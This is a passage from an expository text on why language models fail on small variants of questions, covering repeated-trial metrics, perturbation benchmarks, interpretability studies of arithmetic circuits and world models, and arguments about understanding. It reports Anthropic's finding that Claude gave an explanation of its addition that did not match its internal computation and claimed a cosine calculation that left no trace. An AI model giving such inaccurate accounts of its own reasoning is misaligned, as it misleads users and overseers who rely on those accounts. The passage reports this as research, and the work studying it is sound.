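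The models may do worse because they have memorised far more text than anyone could. If so, a person who knew as many riddles by heart would make some of the same mistakes. Researchers could test this by teaching people the original riddles until they could recite them, then giving them the altered versions without warning. If their accuracy fell from 80% towards the models' 51%, much of the difference that Fascendini and colleagues found would come from what the two groups had read. If it barely changed, the difference would come from how people check a remembered answer against the question.

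## Consistency across repeated trials and families of similar questions

If a model gets Maya's original question right and the version about Tomasz and his jars wrong, one attempt at each isn't enough to tell whether the new names or chance caused the mistake. Asking each question 20 times would separate the two explanations. If the new names always mislead the model, it would get all 20 attempts right on Maya's question and none on Tomasz's. If it is right 80% of the time regardless of the names, it would get about 16 right on each.

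An average score over a whole benchmark doesn't show how the failures are distributed. If the score falls by 5 points, the model could have become slightly less reliable on every question, or it could now always fail on one question in 20.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) borrows two terms from psychological testing. Test-retest reliability is consistency across independent runs of the same prompt with the same settings, and parallel-forms reliability is consistency across prompts that have the same meaning but different wording. People's answers vary between sittings because of mood or tiredness, while a model's vary because of random word selection, small rounding differences in computation, and unannounced updates by the company.

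### Solving a question once and solving it every time

Two measures summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it gets right in all k. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly and its attempts are independent, then for that question

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ  and  pass^k = pᵏ

Two models with the same ordinary accuracy can differ greatly on these measures:

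| Model | One attempt | At least one of four right (pass@4) | All four right (pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every question | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| Always right on 80% of questions, never on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The model in the top row can do every task but is unreliable, so asking it several times and taking the most common answer would help a great deal. This would not help the other model, which fails on the same questions every time.

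*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found that a better model can differ from a weaker one mainly in reliability. It compared programs that use a language model to find the root cause of a fault, running each three times. Replacing the model Luna with a stronger one, Sol, raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but the share solved in some runs and not others fell from over 30% to 7 or 8%. With Luna, one program scored 62%, 69% and 76% on its three runs, while a rival scored between 66% and 71%, so a single run of each could have made either look better.

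### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) tests models repeatedly on one very simple problem. The model is told how many brothers and sisters Alice has, and has to say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is his sister too. The researchers wrote four versions of the problem and ran each one 60 times with each of three sets of instructions.

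| Version | Alice has | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers and 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters and 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters and 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers and 1 sister | 2 |

GPT-4 was right almost every time on version 4 and almost never on version 3. With 60 runs, the standard deviation of a measured success rate is at most 6.5 points, so chance can't plausibly explain such a large difference. The same pattern appeared whether the instructions asked for only the answer or encouraged the model to think first.

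The problem is slightly ambiguous, because Alice's brother could be a half-brother with other sisters. But this ambiguity is in all four versions, so it can't explain why the model succeeded on one and failed on another. The versions are also equally hard by any ordinary standard. Nezhurina and colleagues describe them as differing only in their numbers, although two versions mention the brothers first and two mention the sisters first. The results therefore don't show whether the numbers or the order caused GPT-4's errors, but neither changes the reasoning needed to solve the problem.

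To find out which step was failing, the researchers kept the description of the family and changed the question. One control problem asked how many siblings Alice has, which requires adding the two numbers. Another asked how many brothers her sister has, which requires only repeating a number from the text. A third asked how many girls there are in the family, which requires the same sum as the original problem. The researchers chose the numbers so that the right answers were again 7, 3, 5 and 2, which rules out a preference for particular numbers as the explanation. The models handled all three problems, so they could do the arithmetic, follow the family relations and recognise that Alice is a girl, but they failed when they had to count her among her brother's sisters.

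On versions with low success rates, the most common answers were wrong, so a majority vote over many runs would also have been wrong. But when the larger models did answer correctly, their written reasoning was usually correct too. Nezhurina and colleagues therefore call the models' reasoning fragile rather than absent.

*Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026), the journal version, makes a milder claim than the original, which had "complete reasoning breakdown" in its title. It attributes the deficit to most leading models instead of all of them. Reasoning models did clearly better than the others, but their accuracy still varied strongly between versions of the puzzle. The affected models included DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, which are now old, and newer models may have seen this puzzle in training.

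### A test of simple questions that counts every attempt

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam*, a much broader test of newer models that combines repeated attempts with variants. The title alludes to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of expert-level questions.

The researchers first collected simple mistakes by new models that people had shared widely on social media, then expanded the collection to 500 trial prompts. From these they listed 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects, basic arithmetic and following a formatting rule, and wrote new questions for each. A question had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word (green, yellow, white, blue, blue).

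A question was also included only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This requirement was fairly easy to meet. If each of the 20 attempts had an independent 97% chance of success, at least one would fail 46% of the time. Even so, because of this selection, the scores don't measure how often models fail on simple questions in general.

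The finished test has 544 prompts covering 20 of the abilities. The prompts are grouped into 136 families of four closely related prompts, each family built from one of the original questions. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 432 of the prompts are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which measures whether a model can succeed at least some of the time. The main measure, family pass^4, requires success on every prompt in a family across repeated runs. The five averaged 85.8% on it, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

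Weaker models were much less consistent. Among 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, family pass@4 was always at least 98.5%, but family pass^4 was as low as 18.6%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. A user who tried one of the weaker models a few times could easily conclude that it had mastered a task it would often fail.

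The researchers aimed for tasks that most people can complete, a lower standard than the one they set for models. A person who slipped at random once in every 100 attempts would get all 16 attempts right in 85% of families, about the same as the five best models' average of 85.8%. People would also remember their earlier answers, so four attempts by the same person wouldn't be independent. The models' average therefore doesn't by itself show that they are less reliable than a careful person.

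### Why the failures must be concentrated

Four attempts at each of four prompts make 16 attempts per family. The published scores fit this reading of family pass^4 and rule out a laxer one that requires only one success on each prompt. With one attempt per prompt, a model that is right on 96% of single attempts could fail in at most 16% of families (four times its 4% miss rate), even if no two misses fell in the same family. The lowest scorer among the best five failed in 19.5%, which is more than the laxer reading allows.

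If each of the 16 attempts had an independent 97% chance of success, all 16 would succeed in

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

or 61% of families. At 98% per attempt, the figure would be 72%, which is still below the lowest score among the best five. Their failures must therefore be concentrated in certain families.

A rough calculation shows that the mistakes are concentrated in relatively few families. At 97% accuracy, a model makes about 65 mistakes in 2,176 attempts (136 families × 16). If these were spread at random, they would affect about 52 families, mostly with one mistake each. A model with the five models' average score fails in only about 19 families, with an average of three or four mistakes in each.

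Those three or four mistakes could all come from one prompt that the model nearly always gets wrong, which would mean it can do the task in three versions but not the fourth, much like GPT-4 with Alice's family. They could also be spread over all four prompts, which would mean the model is somewhat unreliable at the task itself. The family score is the same in both cases, so researchers need the success rate for each prompt to see how often one member of a family fails alone, and therefore how much of the inconsistency is sensitivity to a variant.

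A model may fail a prompt every time because the prompt is harder than the other three in its family, not because an inessential feature misleads the model. The picture may also contain a detail that the model can't make out, or the question may be ambiguous. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs "in the forefront" have no steam rising from them, and a model that interprets "forefront" differently from the question's writer could give the same wrong number on every run.

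### Pictures, text and more time to reason

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers on this test to visual perception, so most of the mistakes have little to do with wording. Rojas attributes 31% of wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and another 23% to miscounting objects. Images accompany 316 of the 544 prompts (58%). A prompt with an image was therefore at least 1.9 times as likely to produce a wrong answer as one with text alone.

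More reasoning before answering helped much less with these visual errors than with text and symbolic tasks. One likely reason is that a model that has misread the colour of a letter can reason at length without correcting it. In a text question, the relevant information is still in the prompt, and the model can find a mistake by going back over its steps. Some of the text prompts require the model to manipulate symbols strictly by rule or suppress its usual way of answering. These tasks resemble the ciphers and altered rules on which reasoning models also did better than their predecessors.

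A leading model's overall score on this test therefore mainly measures how reliably it perceives images. The score is weak evidence about whether the model understands a written question such as Maya's, which has no image. Results on the 57 text-only families are better evidence of that than the total.

### Changes to the format of a prompt

A tester can change a question's format without changing its words, for example by putting the answer options in brackets, replacing a colon with a dash or adding a blank line. As Golsefid notes, Sclar and colleagues reported in 2024 that format changes could shift a model's accuracy on a single task by as much as 76 points. A person would barely notice such changes, so the difficulty of the question can't explain a shift that large.

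Hua and colleagues, however, replied in 2025 that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring methods. For example, a program that searches for "Answer: B" will mark a model wrong if a new format leads the model to write "The second option is correct". A model can then lose most of its score without making any mistakes about the subject. Strict scoring still matters to a company whose software has to read the output, but the lost points don't show whether the model could solve the problem.

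Newer models also seem less sensitive to format, since reformatting did little harm to the stronger of the four models that Golsefid tested. But adding an instruction that conflicted with the task, such as a sentence telling the model to disregard part of it, reduced every model's accuracy to below 80% of its starting level. Such an instruction changes more than the format, and a model trained to obey its users has some reason to follow it.

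### Dividing the variation between questions and wordings

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, propose a way to measure how much of a model's inconsistency comes from wording. They give a model many versions of each question and record every answer as 1 (right) or 0 (wrong). They then divide the variance of these scores into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

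The variance between questions is large if the model always succeeds on some questions and always fails on others, while the variance within a question is large if the model's success changes from one version to the next. Suppose a model gets 90% of the versions of one question right and 50% of the versions of another. Its average is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance within the questions is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the second, an average of 0.17. The remaining 0.04 is the variance between the questions. By this measure, wording accounts for 0.17/0.21, or 81%, of the variance.

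The researchers applied the method to multiple-choice benchmarks. They added typos and stray spaces, padded the prompt with quotation marks or line breaks, inserted extra material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and had GPT-4o write paraphrases. A language model and three human experts found that 99.8% of the versions they examined kept all the information needed for the answer.

Variation within questions made up roughly half of the total in most of the models with public parameters, and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. But Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of wording from chance. In the example above, the model might have a 90% chance on one question and a 50% chance on the other, regardless of wording. The calculation would still attribute 81% of the variance to wording. The researchers therefore treat their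 figures as upper limits. Running every version several times would allow them to split the variation within questions into variation between wordings and variation between identical runs.

The falls in average accuracy are easier to interpret. For each type of change, the table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most harmful version, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Model | Typing errors and spacing | Padding | Extra material | Paraphrase |
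|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Choosing the most harmful version makes the drops look larger than those a typical user would see. Typing errors alone lowered Claude's MMLU score by about 2 points. The models also had to reply with the letter of an option, so part of Llama 3.1 8B's large drop under padding may come from failing to follow that instruction.

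Paraphrasing hardly affected any of these models except GPT-5. This counts against the idea that they depend on the exact wording of published questions, although GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and its text may be unusually easy for a language model to read. Damaged words lowered every model's accuracy, and larger size did little to prevent this. Claude was more accurate overall when it wrote out its reasoning, but its average loss from damaged words fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. GPT-5 had almost no opportunity to reason, so its results don't show how well it performs when it can reason fully.

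Small losses of this kind can still affect comparisons between models. A single type of change altered the ranking of the six models with public parameters in 63% of cases. However, when two models are a point apart, a tiny drop in one model's score is enough to reverse their order.

### Edits that change the meaning

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) compared harmless edits with edits that can change the right answer. One task was to decide whether the last line of a conversation contradicts what came before. GPT-4o wrote the edits, and four people checked each one and decided whether the answer should change. There were about 100 edited examples of each type.

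Changes to spelling, capital letters and punctuation made almost no difference to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Llama 3.1 on this task, but negation did. The negation edits included "not" and less obvious forms, such as changing "afraid" to "fearless" or "seldom afraid". On a scale close to percentage points, they lowered GPT-4o's score by 18.5 and Claude 3.5's by 23.7. The score of BERT, which the researchers had trained specifically for the task, fell by 21.4, so the newer models were little or no better at handling negation. Otmakhova and colleagues infer that models tend to check whether the last line shares words with the rest of the conversation and pay too little attention to whether the two are logically consistent.

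Negation can also make a sentence harder to follow, particularly a double negative such as "not unafraid", so some of the loss may come from that difficulty rather than from reliance on shared words. But a person who reads that someone was "fearless" will rarely need a second attempt to see that he wasn't afraid. None of the three newer models was a reasoning model, and the gains that reasoning models made on the questions about Alice's family suggest that they might do better here too. If they did, scores alone wouldn't show whether they were checking their answers more carefully, representing the meaning of the sentence better in the first place, or both, even if a tester repeated the question many times.

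## What the networks compute inside

A model that answers 72 − 27 correctly might have memorised the answer, subtracted column by column, or estimated the size of the answer and worked out its last digit separately. When all three methods give 45, the model's score doesn't show which one it used. But the methods will fail on different variants, because memorisation doesn't help with new numbers, while an estimate can be wrong for any numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the parts of a network produce its output, examine the calculation itself to try to find out which method a model uses.

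### Reading and changing internal values

A network's parameters stay fixed after training. The network uses them to calculate intermediate numbers called activations, which differ from one question to the next. Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, for example from "72" to the equals sign. Neurons then process the information at each position, and their activations raise or lower the scores of possible next words. A circuit is a small set of attention heads and neurons that accounts for most of the network's performance on a particular task.

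Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to read information such as the right answer from a network's activations. But the network may not use everything that a probe can find, so researchers also intervene by changing an activation and observing the output. In ablation, they set the activation to zero or to its average value. In activation patching, they run the network on two questions and copy an activation from one run into the other. For example, if copying an activation from "21 + 17 =" into the run on "226 − 68 =" makes 38 more probable and 158 less probable, that part of the network affects the answer.

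### Addition as rotation around a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out almost completely how a small network does one kind of addition. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a 113-hour clock, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. On this kind of task, networks can memorise first and generalise much later.

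The network represents each number as a position on a circle, so adding two numbers means adding two angles. Going past 113 simply continues around the circle, with no need for a separate step. The network then scores every possible answer c to the sum a + b by

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where k is a whole number that sets how far around the circle each step of 1 goes. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others, but sometimes only slightly lower. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and combines their scores. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, it scores about 1.4 in total, while the right answer scores 5.

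The researchers tested this account by altering the network's computation. When they removed the five circles' contribution from the output, the network did no better than chance, but when they removed everything else, it did slightly better than the unaltered network. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values from simple formulas, and accuracy didn't change.

Because they knew the method, the researchers could trace how it developed. The network memorised its training examples during the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes, it gradually shifted to the circular method, but its performance on new pairs hardly changed. Performance improved suddenly only when a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. A tester who looked only at scores would have missed the progress for most of that time.

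Other networks may solve the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. Nanda and colleagues also point out that their analysis took much manual work on a network with only one task, whereas larger models have many more circuits.

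### Many partial rules for one subtraction

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for a comparable method in four ordinary language models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models no extra training in arithmetic and had them answer questions such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps.

Patching revealed the main circuit in Llama3-8B. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where neurons in the second half of the network build up the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with average values, the model kept 96% of its performance. Only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those later layers were needed.

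The researchers then recorded how each important neuron responded to different pairs of numbers. One neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers lies in a certain range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to simple rules like these. No single rule produces 158, but many raise its score a little, and together they make it the most probable answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

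Two experiments tested whether the rules produce the answers. In the first, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of rule. Accuracy on questions to which the rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it generally fell less on other questions. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer.

In the second experiment, the researchers predicted which neurons would matter for each question from its numbers and right answer, then switched those neurons off. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. In Pythia, switching off 25 of the predicted neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This is good evidence for the account, because arbitrary labels for the neurons wouldn't have predicted which ones each question depended on.

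The same method helped explain the models' errors. The 50 wrong answers the researchers examined had more matching neurons, on average, than 50 right ones, so a lack of applicable rules doesn't seem to be the cause. In the wrong answers, though, the neurons gave the correct number slightly less support in total. A rule may fail to respond to a question it should cover, or respond without raising the right answer enough.

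Nikankin and colleagues also searched copies of Pythia that its developers had saved throughout training for an earlier method that the rules had replaced, but found none. Partial rules already explained most of the arithmetic in the first copy that could do it well, and the final set of rules built up gradually. The researchers suggest that models may adopt simple strategies early and then reinforce them, as simplicity bias would predict.

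The researchers also warn that they chose the categories of rules themselves, so the categories may reflect what people find easy to recognise. Llama3-8B reads any number up to 1,000 as a single token. A model that reads one digit at a time, as the school method requires, might learn a different procedure.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar mixture of methods in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. To add 36 and 59 without writing out steps, the model uses parallel paths, including one that estimates the sum and another that finds its last digit. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's technical paper on the experiments, describes a component that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 90 and 99, only 95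 fits both results.

When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from text written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it reached an answer. In another test, Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no sign of the calculation. Explanations are sometimes accurate, however. When Claude wrote out how to find the square root of 0.64, the researchers found that it had computed the square root of 64 as an intermediate step.

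Some of Claude's circuits combine facts as the question requires. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then answered "Austin". When researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't have changed its answer in this way. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of the findings may be artefacts of the method.

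### Are partial rules a legitimate method?

The rules in these models use features that help determine the answer, unlike the word "left" in Maya's question, which doesn't determine whether any candles went away. If two whole numbers end in 6 and 9, their sum always ends in 5. This rule is incomplete, but it isn't a coincidence of the training data. An estimate that narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers is also incomplete, but the rule and the estimate together determine the answer exactly. People use partial methods too, for example when they check a shopping bill by its approximate total and last digit.

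Partial rules are less reliable if nothing ensures that they cover every case. The school method works for numbers of any length because it repeats the same step for each column. A neuron that promotes answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help when the answer is between 40,000 and 50,000. Nikankin and colleagues argue that no such rule is likely to work for every possible result. A model that relies on partial rules could understand Maya's question perfectly and still get it wrong when the numbers are large.

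Whether a feature counts as core also depends on which versions of the task are included. A model could have last-digit rules that are correct for base-10 addition but give the wrong answer in base 9. GPT-4's errors in base 9 are consistent with this, but nobody outside OpenAI can examine its circuits to check.

These studies are evidence that language models contain patchworks of rules of the kind that simplicity bias could produce. The rules the researchers identified all concern the numbers being added or subtracted, so the studies don't show that they rely on misleading cues.

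### Good routes from an incoherent map

Partial rules can also give good results without fitting together into a consistent picture. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024) studied this by training transformers to give directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each training example listed a starting point, a destination and a series of turns. The street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way connections, and the models never saw a map.

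The model trained on shortest routes did very well by the usual measures. Nearly all its turns were legal, and it found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of locations. A probe could also read the taxi's current intersection from the model's activations 91% of the time.

Making legal moves can be weak evidence that a model keeps track of its situation. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, though it has no information about the board.

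They therefore devised a stricter test, based on a theorem about systems that move between a fixed set of states. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the taxi has the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. The compression score is the share of such pairs of routes for which the model accepts the same continuations after both. A continuation counts as accepted if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. A model with a consistent map would score 1.

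The researchers also tested what happened when a taxi had to make detours. At each step, there was a fixed chance that they would replace the model's chosen turn with a random legal one from which the destination could still be reached. The percentages below are the shares of routes that remained valid.

| Routes used in training | Compression score | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% chance | 75% chance |
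|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with street lengths varied | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The first model rarely recovered from a detour. Its training routes averaged roughly 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of routes of that length would include at least one. The share of valid routes fell by almost that much.

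Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the routes that the model trained on random journeys produced. The map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors couldn't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the rate the model made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

A second score measured whether the models distinguished between different places. The model trained on shortest routes recognised only 20% of the continuations that were legal from one place but not from another. This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because its training data contained no roundabout routes, so even a perfect predictor of shortest routes would give many legal continuations a low probability. This objection doesn't apply to the compression score, because the shortest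 route from an intersection to a destination doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

Training on random journeys raised the distinction score to 100% and made the model far more resistant to detours. The broader data seem to have taught it much more about the streets, as varied training examples did for the letter puzzles. But it still accepted the same continuations in only half of the compression tests.

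The researchers found similar inconsistency in language models they had not trained. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle for three people when the clues fully determined the answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its judgements about which further clues were allowed usually differed between the two sets (a compression score of 0.21). These scores are based on the models' outputs, so they show that the models are inconsistent but not which circuit is responsible.

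In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues turned to planetary orbits. According to Newton, the force between two bodies is

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained a transformer on orbits, then gave it a small amount of information about a new task and examined how it extrapolated. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have tended towards Newton's forces. This one predicted orbits very accurately, but when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions of force, they found a nonsensical law.

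*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the force law did not emerge even in a model the size of GPT-2 trained on up to 20 billion tokens. It compares such a model to Kepler, who described the shape of planetary orbits before Newton explained them. Kepler's ellipses are a legitimate way to predict an undisturbed orbit, so the lack of a force law doesn't mean the model relied on a misleading cue. But an ellipse would no longer fit the orbit if another large body passed nearby, whereas Newton's law would still apply.

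### Tracing what goes wrong when a question changes

*Fragile Reasoning* examined how small edits to GSM8K questions affect models internally. The researchers made 677 pairs of questions. In 341 pairs they changed people's names, and in 336 they changed the format of a number, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each set to always choose the most probable next word.

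For up to 60 failures per model, the researchers copied activations at the changed words from the run on the original question into the run on the edited one. If this restored the right answer, the effect that caused the failure had probably passed through those positions at the patched layer. The researchers also tried to repair the models. The last column of the table gives the share of failures that the most successful repair corrected.

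| Model | Flips after new names | Flips after new number format | Failures fixed by patching | Best repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 | 12.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 | 7.2% |

The researchers conclude that failures in Llama-3 are localised, while those in Mistral and Qwen are spread through the network. To see when the failures began, they converted the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next word. In all three models, predictions for the original and edited questions diverged about two layers earlier, on average, when the answer flipped than when it stayed the same. In Mistral, the internal difference between the two versions was 1.7 times as large for flipped questions as for stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the final layer. A small early difference could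 therefore grow into a different answer. However, a measure of this growth predicted only modestly well which answers would flip.

The best repair for each model was a steering vector, a fixed correction added to the activations. Retraining a few selected layers did about as well, correcting 11.3% of Llama-3's failures. A method that edits individual weights made Qwen slightly worse and often caused malformed text. Even in Llama-3, where patching had located most failures, the best repair left nearly nine in ten uncorrected. Patching uses activations from the original question, which a general repair has to do without.

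Patching recovered none of Qwen's answers, which is puzzling. Copying the activations at all the changed words in the earliest layer should give the network almost the same information as the original question, so at least some answers should recover. One possible reason is that the edited text splits into a different number of tokens, which would make it harder to match positions between the two runs. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that Qwen's failures are spread through the network.

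Mistral's flip rate also needs checking. Because a flip counts only if the original answer was right, Mistral must have solved at least 63.1% of the original questions in the number-format group. A later version of the model scored only 39.7% on ordinary GSM8K questions in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. Different prompts may explain the gap, or one of the studies may have extracted answers incorrectly.

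### Misspelt words and diverted attention

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* traced a different kind of failure in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers altered 10% of the words in each question by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent letters. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with replaced letters and to 56.9% with swapped letters. Adding fillers such as "um" lowered it only to 84.0%, so longer prompts alone didn't cause the fall.

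A misspelling can split a familiar word into several unusual tokens. The researchers found that these fragments often received more attention than expected for their number, an effect they called attention diversion. Simply reducing the attention to suspicious tokens made the models perform worse, which suggests the models were using the fragments to work out the intended words.

To separate the effects of the fragments from those of the diverted attention, the researchers took 100 GSM8K questions with swapped letters and replaced one or both effects' sources with their counterparts from the run on the correctly spelt question. The table shows the share of lost accuracy that each replacement recovered. Negative figures mean that accuracy fell further.

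| Model | Points lost | Attention restored | Token content restored | Both restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | −41% | 56% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | −25% | 25% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | −59% | −27% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | −164% | 21% | −50% |

Restoring attention alone hurt performance because the model then attended to the right positions while they still contained the wrong tokens. Restoring both helped three of the models substantially. The figures for Qwen are especially uncertain because it had lost only 14 points.

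The number of fragments doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy. In a test on the larger Llama-3.3-70B, errors typical of scanned text broke up more words than swapped letters did, but they lowered GSM8K accuracy only from 95% to 91%, while swapped letters lowered it to 79%. The researchers suggest that the fragments from scanning errors are more familiar to the model.

Swapping characters did the most harm when it affected a number. Of the questions that the four smaller models had originally solved, they got 77% wrong when the swap affected a number and 33% wrong when it didn't. But part of the measured drop in accuracy isn't brittleness, because swapping digits can change the question. If 34 becomes 43, a model that gives a different answer may be calculating correctly, and a person couldn't recover the original number either.

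The attempted repairs worked only in some conditions. A spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to wrong keys on BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about a passage, but it made results worse when letters were swapped. When Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the questions first, it recovered half the accuracy lost to wrong keys on GSM8K. On BoolQ, the same approach reduced accuracy from 73% to 13%, because the model also rewrote parts of the passage that it needed. A specialised program detected damaged words fairly well but restored the original only 67–70% of the time, and produced no significant improvement for any model on either test.

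Giving the models the original tokens restored their accuracy completely. This was inevitable, since it amounts to asking the original question, but it shows that the failure was in how the models read the text rather than in their arithmetic. A model that subtracts whenever the word "left" appears fails for a different reason.

The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. Wrong keys lowered its average accuracy by 9.3 points with reasoning off and by 14.7 points with it on. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning carries early reading errors forward, but they couldn't check this because OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to the model's activations. Companies can examine their own models, but the work is slow. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words. Modern models can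 write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

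## Whether brittleness shows a lack of understanding

Fodor and others infer from failures on small variants that language models don't understand what they are doing. In its simplest form, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person or machine that understands a task can handle its close variants.
2. Language models fail on close variants of tasks they can do.
3. So language models don't understand those tasks.

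The conclusion follows if both premises are true and their words have the same meaning in both. If "fail" means making an occasional mistake, the second premise is true of every model, but the first then implies that anyone who understands a task never makes a mistake on it, which is false of people. If "handle" means usually getting the answer right, the first premise is more plausible, but the second is harder to establish. GPT-4o still answered most school mathematics questions correctly when an irrelevant clause lowered its score by 32 points.

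### Accounts on which the first premise holds

The philosopher Alison Hills has argued that someone who understands why something is so can handle similar cases as well as repeat the explanation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) cites her for the view that understanding lets an agent cope with new circumstances and predict what would happen if things were different. A pupil who understands why Maya has 45 candles left can work out that Maya would have 72 if nobody had bought any. If the pupil can recite "72 minus 27" but still answers 45 in that case, she has only memorized the words of the explanation.

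This account makes the first premise true almost by definition, but it doesn't specify how similar the cases must be or how many a person must get right.

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, reach the premise through a different argument. They hold that people understand through concepts, which are compact internal models of how things in the world cause one another. For example, Ptolemy needed many circles moving on other circles to describe the planets' paths, Kepler needed one ellipse for each planet, and Newton derived the ellipses from gravity. A compact causal model covers new cases without further learning, so a system with such a model should be robust. They describe brittleness as a key indicator that understanding is missing. But brittleness can mislead, as it would with the hurried adult who understands subtraction but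 subtracts at the sight of "left".

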